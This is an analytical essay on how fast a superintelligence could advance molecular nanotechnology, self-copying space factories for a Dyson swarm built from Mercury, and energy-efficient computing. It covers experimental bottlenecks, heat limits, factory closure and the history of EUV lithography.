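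CBN's papers don't report a building speed, but taking a picture after every attempt is slow, and each molecule delivers only one pair of carbon atoms. If each pair took an hour, placing a billion atoms would take 57,000 years.

The experiments largely settle the dispute about sticky fingers, since the tool releases its carbon where it should, in a vacuum and without water. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter, describes this as substantial support for Drexler, but adds that there are still few reactions and that the longest carbon chain has only four atoms. Smalley's concern about a short list therefore remains unresolved.

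### Proteins and DNA

Cells already contain molecular machines that work at room temperature. In bacteria, a ribosome builds proteins at up to about 20 amino acids per second. At that speed, it needs about six minutes to make all the protein in another ribosome. Drexler proposed in 1981 that engineers could start from designed proteins, and in his exchange with Smalley he again suggested using machines that work in liquid to build the first ones that work without it.

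AI has made more progress on this route than on any other, through tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Researchers have also designed proteins that fit together like an axle and a wheel. DNA structures are easier to design than proteins because DNA strands pair up by simple rules. In 2018 a German team built an arm of folded DNA that an electric field could point in a chosen direction within milliseconds.

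The main weakness of these materials is that they are soft. A protein part is a few hundred times less stiff than a diamond part of the same shape. The formula for thermal motion implies that a diamond arm that strays by 0.02 nanometres would stray by about 0.3 nanometres if made of protein, more than the distance between neighbouring sites. Enzymes avoid this problem by gripping the target molecule itself. A protein machine could do the same, or it could handle larger blocks that click into place, but it could not simply move an arm to any chosen atom and start a reaction there. Engineers would probably have to build several generations of machines, each stiffer than the last.

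Biology also shows how hard it is to design something that copies itself. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that can grow on its own in a laboratory. Their first design, based mostly on existing knowledge of biology, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded after three cycles of design, construction and testing, but still did not know what 149 of the genes did. A superintelligence might have worked out many of those functions from published data. But the researchers started with a living cell and only had to remove genes from it, whereas the designer of a new self-copying machine has no working example.

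### Could a superintelligence do it quickly?

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology using proteins. It would design the proteins on a computer and order them from laboratories, and they would assemble themselves into crude machines that could build better ones. This plan depends on the quality of the AI's thinking, because the designs would have to work with little or no testing.

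The forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* objects that nobody knows enough about the parts of molecular machines. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have measured every component on it. No comparable catalogue exists for molecular parts. AI would probably need years of work in excellent laboratories, according to the post, although better robots and automated factories could change this.

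Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. In 2008 he had considered predicting protein shapes the least likely step on the way to nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen because they were predictable. A much weaker AI later did it for natural proteins. This is a fair reason to be wary of calling a calculation hopeless. It is weaker evidence that AI doesn't need measurements, since AlphaFold learned from a large archive of them.

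Another reply to the post is that a designer needs calculations that take a lot of computing power only for a few basic building blocks. Chip designers, for example, simulate a single transistor in detail but use simple rules for the whole circuit. But someone has to measure the building blocks first. In a passage from his later book *Radical Abundance* that one commenter quotes, Drexler himself points out that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull on a sample until it breaks.

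Small uncertainties add up if nobody tests the parts. If a machine needs 30 different proteins and each design has a 95 per cent chance of working, there is only a 21 per cent chance that all 30 will work. Testing each protein separately and replacing the failures would solve this, but it would take at least one more round of experiments.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked at the other route, in which machines build directly with diamond-like material. The title uses Yudkowsky's name for self-copying machines of this kind. titotal, who works on simulations at this scale, consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had received a five-year grant in 2008 to test some of Freitas and Merkle's ideas. Moriarty's group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms by mechanical force alone, but it never built anything out of diamond. titotal doubted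 that even a very capable AI could develop the technology quickly.

A commenter who heads a molecular nanotechnology company largely agreed, writing that simulations of these reactions take days or weeks and still don't match laboratory results. For example, silicon and gold surfaces rearrange themselves in ways that computationally practical methods fail to predict. AI could help a lot with gears and bearings, which are large and stiff enough for simpler calculations. But like people, it would need years of laboratory work to learn which reactions succeed.

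The commenter overstated some of this, suggesting that the most accurate methods could handle nothing larger than helium, when chemists routinely use them for small molecules. Other participants replied that an AI might find a restricted set of reactions that follow simpler rules. One guessed that 10,000 of the best scientists, with a billion years to think and almost no experiments, would have a 40 per cent chance of success. The head of the company compared this to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where more thinking doesn't help.

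CBN's results, which appeared more than two years later, give some support to each side. When the tool pulls back, either the bond between its germanium atom and the carbon pair or the bond between the carbon pair and the workpiece must break. Cowie and colleagues calculated energies of 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts for these bonds, respectively, so the carbon should, if anything, have stayed on the tool, but in the experiments it nearly always transferred to the workpiece. The difference of 0.06 electronvolts is about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, which is close to the error of even good computational methods. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement did reproduce the transfer.

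Calculation worked better when the difference in bond strength was large. Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would pull silicon atoms out while keeping its own carbon. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of its bond to the carbon it carried to 5.49 electronvolts, about 0.3 more than the bond to the workpiece. They also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool never lost its carbon in 163 attempts. A superintelligence could look for reactions like this, where one outcome is so strongly favoured that a rough calculation is enough to predict it. That would avoid many experiments, but it would also leave fewer reactions to use, which was Smalley's concern.

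### From present tools to a machine that copies itself

Design has been ahead of experiment for a long time. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published calculations for a set of nine tools that could build diamond and make more of themselves. The work took about 100,000 processor-hours, which a thousand processors can finish in about four days. In 2017 CBN applied for a patent on using simulations to plan the order of building steps, which *Build sequences for mechanosynthesis* (Allis, Barton and colleagues, 2019) describes. CBN published its first reaction eight years after it applied. Few people worked on the problem during this time, so a large programme could have gone much faster, but faster design alone would have saved little time.

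The remaining work on the dry route looks roughly like this:

| Step | What would set the pace | Does small size help? |
|---|---|---|
| Find enough reactions to build solid objects | Experiments | Little, because preparing and checking take most of the time |
| Make tools reusable and run many at once | Experiments and practical skill | Little at first |
| Build and test moving parts | Experiments and serial time | Yes, because wear tests are quick |
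| Combine the parts into a machine that copies itself | Design, then serial time | Partly |
| Multiply the machine | Operations per second | Enormously |

AI could search for reactions in many laboratories at once, with different microscopes testing different reactions. Microscopes of this kind cost very roughly a million dollars each, so a thousand would cost a small fraction of the price of a large data centre. However, a reaction that starts from the product of another can't be tested until that product has been made.

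Practical skill also matters. Barrera and colleagues report that some tool molecules suddenly stop working while the microscope is scanning, for reasons they don't understand. But better equipment can make some skill unnecessary. The team's earlier method took from a few hours to a month to produce a clean, flat silicon tip. The team then designed a small chip that needs only five minutes of heating at 1,200 °C. An AI that found more improvements like this could shorten every later experiment.

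Tools that work only once are a bigger obstacle. A machine with a billion atoms would use up half a billion of CBN's molecules, so a factory needs tools that it can reload. The factory also needs to run without a person checking images. Software could take over that job fairly soon, because each state of the tool produces a recognisable kind of image.

Moving parts come next. Even a small bearing needs a few hundred atoms arranged in three dimensions, compared with 18 in CBN's flat pattern. Once built, such a bearing could move so fast that engineers would learn in an afternoon whether it wears out. Until the machines that build the bearings became faster, making the next version would take much longer than testing it.

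A self-copying machine also needs instructions, energy and raw materials. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and that a tiny machine made of rare materials would have the same problem in nature. A machine in a factory would avoid this problem because its owners can supply purified chemicals. They could also control it with an external computer, which would make the first self-copying machine much simpler than a living cell.

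The total time depends mostly on how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence, and nobody knows that number. If there are 300 rounds and each takes a week, the work takes almost six years. If AI cuts each round to a day, the work takes ten months. To meet Cotra's forecast of "a year or two", each of the 300 rounds could take at most about two and a half days. That seems possible for testing single reactions on a microscope that is already cold and prepared. It is less likely for rounds that require chemists to make a new tool molecule or engineers to build a new instrument. The protein route has a similar problem, since making the DNA, producing the protein and testing it usually takes at least a week.

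Copying could then be fast or slow, depending on how quickly the machine works. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology uses the example of a two-kilogram microscope that performs ten operations per second. The table shows what different speeds would mean for a machine of a billion atoms that places one atom per operation, and for growing from one machine to a kilogram of them, which takes about 55 doublings:

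| Operations per second | Time for one copy | Time to reach one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | about 175 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | just under 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 15 hours |

Only the last row matches the speed Drexler calculated. The first machine to copy itself would probably be much slower, because its designers would care more about making it work than about its speed. They could then use it to build faster ones, but at a thousand operations per second, each new version would still take 12 days.

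## Megastructures in space

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might take a planet apart and surround its star with the material, to use all the star's light. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) recounts that he first described a hollow sphere two to three metres thick, but soon clarified that "a solid shell or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible". A Dyson swarm avoids this problem because it consists of separate collectors, each following its own orbit.

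The collectors in a Dyson swarm need little new science. Mirrors, solar cells and heat engines all exist, and engineers could test a single collector before making more. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied how to build a swarm, envisions one made mostly of huge mirrors. In a talk, he said it was conservative to assume that people could take a planet apart, and daring to assume that they would have super-strong materials and wouldn't need to. People still lack an industry in space that could make enough mirrors.

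### Dismantling Mercury

The best-known calculation comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. A Dyson swarm would power their plan to colonise the reachable universe, and the title refers to the six hours of the Sun's output, at most, that launching the probes would take. They propose to make the swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and about 70 per cent metal. The work would go in a loop:

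1. Machines on Mercury build one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which throw material into space.
3. Factories turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun. This takes five years.
4. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which allows the launchers to throw up more material.

A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this reaches Mercury as useful power and that a tenth of that power lifts material, which leaves 300 watts. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, so 300 watts can lift roughly 1,050 kilograms in a year. Half of that is usable, and a square metre of collector weighs 3.9 kilograms, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Each square metre therefore launches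 enough material in a year for about 135 more, which start working five years later. As an equation:

dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

Here A is the total collector area and t is the time in years, so dA/dt is the area added per year. No new collectors arrive in the first five years. In the next five, the area grows from one square kilometre to 676, and later it doubles about every eight and a half months. Under this simplified equation, Mercury is used up after about 36 years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

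Changing one assumption at a time in the simplified equation gives:

| Change | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 years |
| Starting array ten times smaller | 38 years |
| A tenth as much energy for lifting | 59 years |
| Processing takes 50 years instead of five | 240 years |
| Processing takes six months | 6 years |

The swarm has to double about 55 times, so starting with a tenth of the starting area adds only a little over three doublings. A longer processing time delays the swarm far more because it slows every doubling, as slow construction does in Binder's calculations for factories on Earth. To finish within two years, the factories would have to cut the processing time to about five weeks.

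Exponential growth also requires every step of the production loop to be in place. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do every task, including building more factories, and they expect AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia. Their 31-year timeline starts when the first automated mine and factory are working on Mercury. A superintelligence could shorten the time before that with better designs, and run enough copies of itself to manage the work.

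### How much a factory can make for itself

*Closure* is the share of its own parts that a self-copying factory can make. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a Moon factory, designed by a study group in the summer of 1980, that was supposed to reach full closure. A 100-tonne "seed" would land with robots for mining, paving and assembly, and unpacking would take a year. The factory would then use about 1.7 megawatts of solar power to make 100 tonnes of its own components per working year, enough for one copy. Each working year would take two calendar years, presumably because the factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. After 20 calendar years there would be 512 factories.

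The group chose the one-year copying time as a plausible target and called its figures for the components crude estimates. It did work out what closure requires. Suppose a factory contains N kinds of parts, and making each kind requires, on average, q further kinds for the extra machines. Those need more parts in turn, and the total comes to

N / (1 − q)

Starting with 1,000 kinds of parts, the final list has 2,000 kinds if q is 0.5 and 10,000 if q is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends. NASA considered full closure possible in principle, since the world's industry makes all its own machines, but noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

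The last few per cent are also the hardest to get out of the ground. The study compared how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product:

| What the factory is made of | Chemical elements | Soil for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The simplified lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| The average mix of minerals that Americans use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Everything US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |

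All three reach 90 per cent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The remaining 10 per cent takes much more soil because some elements are very rare on the Moon. A superintelligent AI could help a lot here by finding designs that need fewer elements, but engineers would still have to check that the substitutes worked.

### Starting small

Later engineers tried to avoid landing a complete factory. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment from Earth and cannot copy itself at first. It uses poor alloys to make cruder machines, which are 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, and these machines make better ones. After six generations and about 20 years, the industry makes everything it needs.

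In the cheapest version, rockets deliver a total of 12 tonnes to the Moon, which ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. A version with faster manufacturing needs 41 tonnes from Earth but ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. These totals exclude the cost of developing the technology and of paying people on Earth to steer the robots until they can work alone, though AI could do the steering instead.

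The results depend heavily on production speed. In the main model, each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts per hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At 0.1 kilograms per hour, a 300-kilogram printer running 70 per cent of the time needs about six months to print its own mass, and a generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest using the printers to make moulds and then casting the parts, which is much faster. If limited sunlight lets the factories run for only 40 per cent of the lunar month instead of 70, the industry ends up less than a tenth of the size.

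### Why chips come last

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that factories could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. The 1980 group called the remainder "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These weigh little, so a young industry can import them.

Bearings and computer chips are hard to make because they require tools of similar precision. The balls in a good bearing are round to about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and the machines that grind them need good bearings too. A chip factory also needs extremely pure chemicals, very clean rooms and machines that contain many chips. The 1980 design allowed only about three tonnes for making electronics, whereas a single machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than the entire 100-tonne seed. Older kinds of chips need simpler equipment, and Metzger and colleagues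 expect to start with these. In their plan, lunar factories make 90 per cent of the electronics needed there in the third generation, but the chips are imported until the fifth, after dust-free laboratories have been built for the printing machines.

Importing the last few per cent of parts from Earth becomes impossible as the industry grows. If the NASA factory made 96 per cent of its own parts by mass, each copy would still need four tonnes from Earth, so 511 copies would need about 2,000 tonnes. For the full swarm, even one gram of chips per square kilometre of collector would total about 42 billion tonnes, more than 20 years of world steel production.

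An industry on Mercury would need good chips early. A signal from Earth takes roughly 10 to 23 minutes to get there and back, so an AI on Earth couldn't control a robot's hands in real time. The first machines would have to be sent with enough computers to run a capable AI, and factories on Mercury would later have to make more.

### Getting rid of the heat

Energy beamed to Mercury eventually turns into heat unless it leaves with the launched material, and in a vacuum the planet can lose heat only by radiating it. The power it radiates is

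P = σST⁴

where S is the surface area, T the temperature in kelvin and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that sending the Sun's entire output to Mercury would heat the surface to about 97,000 K. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K, and even the most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000 K.

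Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The post assumes that one joule turns into heat for every joule that lifts material. If only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, there could be up to nine. The surface temperature then sets a minimum time:

| Surface temperature | One joule of heat per joule of lifting | Nine joules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
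| 2,000 K | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 4,000 K | 52 years | 470 years |

This is a serious error in the 31-year estimate, and faster thinking would not fix it. But the limit matters much less to someone who just wants a lot of energy. In the simplified equation, the surface reaches 2,000 K after about 26 years. By then the swarm would cover less than a millionth of the sphere around the Sun but would already deliver about four million times as much power as humanity uses now.

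Lighter collectors would largely solve the heat problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention films a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by stiffer struts. If the struts weighed very little, the swarm would need only about 0.2 per cent of Mercury, and at 2,000 K the planet could shed the heat in 3 to 25 years. The blog post also suggests mining asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are spread out. They contain enough material for the thin collectors, but most orbit where sunlight is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury.

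The finished swarm would also have to shed heat. If a closed layer of collectors in Mercury's orbit absorbed all the sunlight, it would settle at about 360 °C, too hot for ordinary solar cells. Mirrors and heat engines would withstand that heat better. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the layer would settle at about 120 °C, but it would need almost seven times the area.

### Keeping the collectors apart

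To catch light going in every direction, the collectors need orbits at many different angles, and these orbits cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimated how long it takes for an average collector to be in a collision if nobody steers the swarm and the orbits are random:

t ≈ P / (2πF)

P is the time of one orbit, and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. A full swarm at Earth's distance has about two months, and one at Mercury's distance has about two weeks. A swarm that blocks 1 per cent of the light at Earth's distance has about 16 years.

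Collisions at these speeds throw out fragments that destroy more collectors. Lacki calculates that this chain reaction could grind down a full swarm at Earth's distance in a little over two days. The collectors' gravitational pull on each other causes problems much more slowly, over about a thousand orbits. In later work, *Dust to Dust* (2026) predicts that an unguided full swarm on random orbits would "immediately self-destruct", and *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) grants that a swarm could be built within decades but questions whether anyone could maintain a large enough one for very long.

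Armstrong and Sandberg consider collisions a minor difficulty, because orderly orbits exist and the collectors have plenty of energy for steering. Enough copies of a capable AI could plan the orbits. Broken collectors are harder to deal with. If each collector measures one square kilometre, the swarm has 4 × 10¹⁶ of them. If one in a million fails each year, more than a thousand fail every second, and machines have to reach each one before it hits something.

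Extremely light reflectors could hover instead of orbiting, which would avoid crossing orbits. Sunlight pushes on a reflector, and this push cancels the Sun's gravity if the reflector weighs about 1.5 grams per square metre, roughly a fiftieth as much as office paper. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) shows that a group of hovering reflectors is normally unstable but could in principle stabilise itself if it formed a dense cloud around the star. The simplified model assumes rigid, perfectly reflecting discs, whereas a real film would wrinkle and wear.

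### Travel and repairs

NASA's MESSENGER probe, launched in 2004, took more than six and a half years to reach orbit around Mercury because it saved fuel by repeatedly flying past planets. A direct flight takes about 105 days but needs a much more powerful rocket, partly because Mercury has no atmosphere to slow the spacecraft down. Good opportunities for such a flight arise roughly every 116 days. If the first factory on Mercury broke a part that it couldn't make, a replacement might take seven months to arrive.

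First-of-a-kind factories on Earth usually need changes after they start up, and the first factory on another world probably would too. Five repairs that each had to wait for a delivery could add almost three years. An AI could reduce this delay by sending plenty of spare parts, landing several different factories at once, or solving most of the problems first on the Moon, which is about three days away. But Mercury is much hotter by day and has different soil, so some problems would appear only there.

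### What exists so far

Companies and space agencies have made useful things in space, but only in small amounts and almost always from materials brought from Earth. The American company Varda, for example, made crystals of an HIV drug in orbit and landed them in Utah in February 2024. The jobs of a self-copying factory compare with past demonstrations as follows:

| Job | A demonstration |
|---|---|
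| Collect lunar soil | China's Chang'e-6 brought just under 2 kg to Earth in 2024 |
| Extract something useful on another world | NASA's MOXIE made 122 g of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023 |
| Make parts in space | Printers on the International Space Station made plastic parts in 2014 and metal ones in 2024, from supplies sent from Earth |
| Make solar cells from lunar soil | Blue Origin did this on Earth with artificial soil |

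MOXIE was an experiment that was never meant to produce much, but the NASA seed would have to make about 800,000 times as much material every year as MOXIE did, all of it as finished machines. Nobody has built a working machine on the Moon from lunar material, and even on Earth no single factory makes all of its own parts.

Much of the remaining work could happen on Earth, where a failed test is cheaper and spare parts arrive within days. NASA's group recommended starting with a simple self-copying system in a laboratory. Engineers could use artificial lunar soil and vacuum chambers to learn how small a factory can be while still making everything it needs to copy itself, but testing whether it keeps working through a year of copying would still take a year.

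## Computers near the limits of physics

Companies already make computer chips in enormous numbers, and each generation uses less energy per operation. A computer near the thermodynamic limit would come at the end of this long series of improvements, whereas the first molecular assembler would be a new kind of machine. Physics allows much better chips than today's, but chipmakers have often needed new machines to make better chips.

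### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. A memory cell that may hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The disorder that the cell loses has to go into its surroundings as heat, and for each bit this takes at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K), E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A colder chip has a lower limit, but on Earth cooling saves nothing. At 3 K the limit is a hundred times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator would use 99 joules to move each joule of heat back up to room temperature.

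Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, studied how close ordinary chips could get. CMOS is the standard way of building chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so each one takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 250 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but an operation involves much more than one bit. The size of the gap depends on the comparison:

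| Comparison for one 16-bit operation | Minimum energy (joules) | H100's use compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a single bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 250 million times |
| Erasing 16 bits, the least that is lost when two 16-bit numbers become one | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 15 million times |
| One erasure for each of 480 switches in a very efficient circuit | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 500,000 times |
| One erasure for each of the H100's roughly 15,000 switches | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 17,000 times |

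The number of switches in the H100 is a rough estimate that divides all the chip's transistors among its operations and assumes that a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle. On this estimate, each switch uses about 17,000 times the Landauer limit, and the chip also uses many more switches than the arithmetic needs. Nvidia's later B200, announced in 2024, performs about 1.6 times as many operations per joule, a small gain compared with the remaining gap to the Landauer limit.

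### Where the energy goes

Part of the gap is a safety margin against errors. Heat jostles the electrons in a transistor, and the chance that it pushes them over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, the chance is one half, which makes the transistor useless. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, so limiting the whole chip to about one such error a year would require a barrier of 64 kT, or 92 times the Landauer limit. Greater intelligence can't remove this margin, although a chip that corrected its own errors could work with a smaller one.

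The other losses are much larger. The figures for gates, signals and memory come from Ho and colleagues:

| Action | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a bit safely against heat | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 92 |
| Charge a wire 100 nanometres long at 0.7 volts | 10⁻¹⁷ | 3,400 |
| Switch a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Send a bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
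| Read a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes more than a hundred times as much energy as calculating with it. Designers therefore try to use each number many times before the chip has to fetch another.

The energy needed to charge a wire grows with its length and with the square of the voltage. Making wires thinner hardly helps, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has stayed about the same since at least 2007. Cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut this energy by a factor of 49. But at such low voltages, transistors no longer switch off properly, so current leaks through them and errors become more common.

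A better transistor design can prevent almost all leakage. In a chip the size of the H100, transistors of an older, flat design would leak about 520 watts, nearly the chip's whole power budget. In a newer type, the *FinFET*, the channel that carries the current stands up like a fin, and the control electrode wraps around it. The same number of FinFETs would leak about a hundredth of a watt. Researchers at Hitachi described an early version in 1989, and Intel began mass production about 22 years later.

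Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, and it is optimistic for a whole computer because it mainly counts the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. AI chips have doubled in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would reach this limit in the mid-2040s. Even then, a 16-bit operation would take about 75,000 times as much energy as erasing 16 bits.

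Software can improve faster than chips. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through better software and hardware. Chip efficiency that doubles every 2.7 years rises by only about 30 per cent a year, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere. A superintelligence could probably find more savings of this kind without waiting for a factory, but they would not bring the chips themselves any closer to the Landauer limit.

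### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erases almost nothing could use less energy. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information. A *Toffoli gate* has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two values unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original values, so it loses no information. Physics sets no minimum energy for such a gate, as *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) explains.

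A *reversible computer*, built from gates like this, would soon fill its memory with intermediate results. It could clear them without erasing anything by copying out the answer and then running the whole calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps.

The circuits also have to switch gently. When an ordinary chip charges a wire, it loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t that is much longer than RC, where R is the resistance, the loss is only about

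(RC / t) × CV²

Taking twice as long to switch therefore halves the energy loss. Engineers call this slow switching *adiabatic*. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, also describes the loss as roughly proportional to speed. It adds that a circuit can recover a bit's energy only if it reverses the steps that produced the bit. Otherwise it loses the full energy of an ordinary switch, which is far above the Landauer limit.

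In 1984 JASON, a group that advises the US government on science, recommended using reversible logic to save energy in chips, and about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips since then. One of the latest is Ice River, from the London start-up Vaire. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives its energy-recovery factor as 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, equivalent to savings of about 29 and 44 per cent. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley is quoted in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit* as saying that the company deliberately kept the logic simple and put most of its effort into the *resonator*, the part that recycles the energy.

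FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones, and reports that Vaire hopes to have a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. A 4,000-fold improvement would be extremely hard to achieve. About as much energy flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, but the reversible chip sends most of it back to the power supply. If the supply and the circuit lose 10 per cent of that energy each cycle, the chip can be at most ten times more efficient. For it to be 4,000 times more efficient, they could lose only one part in 4,000.

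Slower chips also make little economic sense while chips are expensive. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Suppose a reversible version costs the same, runs half as fast and uses half the energy per operation. Doing the same work in the same time would require a second $30,000 chip and save about $1,500 of electricity.

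The calculation changes if chips become a hundred times cheaper. Three chips at $300 each, running at a third of the speed, would cost $1,900 in total, including $1,000 of electricity, well below the $3,300 for a single fast chip. Cheap automated factories would therefore make reversible computing more attractive, even if nobody improved the circuits.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The history of *extreme ultraviolet lithography*, or EUV, shows how long a major advance in chipmaking can take. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting the pattern on a mask onto a light-sensitive layer, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most advanced earlier machines. Air and glass absorb it, so EUV machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The main steps were:

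| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT reports the first images |
| 1990 | AT&T prints patterns as fine as 50 nanometres |
| 2006 | The Dutch company ASML ships prototypes to two research centres |
| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine to Samsung |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production machine |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with chips made this way |

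Disbelief caused some of the early delay. Kinoshita (2005) recalls that his audience in 1986 seemed unwilling to believe he had made an image with X-rays, as people then called this light. The same year, AT&T researchers proposed a similar project to the US government. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that a reviewer replied that nobody would ever need to print features of 0.1 micrometres on silicon chips. Six years later, in 1992, Intel committed $200 million. A superintelligence would probably have seen the potential at once and saved several of those years, if someone had trusted its judgement enough to pay. Chipmakers also had less reason to hurry while their older machines kept improving.

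Engineers spent most of the remaining time making the machines work. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) recounts that they had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but the German company Zeiss solved that problem fairly early. The light source took much longer. In the design that succeeded, a laser hits 50,000 tiny droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light.

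Better thinking might have helped with the choice of light source. Researchers started with six candidates and initially rated tin plasma last, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. But choosing tin plasma did not make it powerful enough. In 2007, the company Cymer was promoting an unstable 30-watt source. Nanowerk (2014) put the power in actual machines that April at only about 10 to 15 watts, when mass production needed at least 100. ASML's engineers eventually reached 250 watts, enough to print 125 wafers an hour, whereas a 10-watt source could print only five if output is proportional to power.

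Chipmakers then had to adapt their factories. They needed new masks, new light-sensitive chemicals and new design software, and a change to one often affected the others. They took one or two generations of chips to learn to use the machines well. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped by agreeing in 2012 to pay for part of ASML's research, but nine years still passed between the pre-production machine and the first phones with chips made this way.

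Suppliers became the main constraint once the machines worked. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only 15 per cent of it. In 2022 ASML wanted to raise production from 40 machines a year to about 60. It had to hire people and build cleanrooms, but getting its suppliers to expand was harder.

With better ideas and earlier funding, engineers could probably have built the 2006 prototypes many years sooner. The next 13 years would have been harder to shorten, because engineers were improving a complicated machine through repeated tests. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, had once expected mass production in 2006. AI could have run more of the tests in simulation and developed several designs at once, but engineers would still have had to run each new light source in a real vacuum chamber, next to real mirrors.

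### From a design to a working chip

Many improvements don't need a new kind of machine. A company can design a more efficient chip and have an existing factory make it. For advanced chips, the rough times are:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design the chip and check the design | 1 to 3 years |
| Make the masks | Several weeks |
| Process the wafers | About 3 months |
| Package and test the chips | Several weeks |
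| Build and equip a new factory, if needed | 2 to 4 years |

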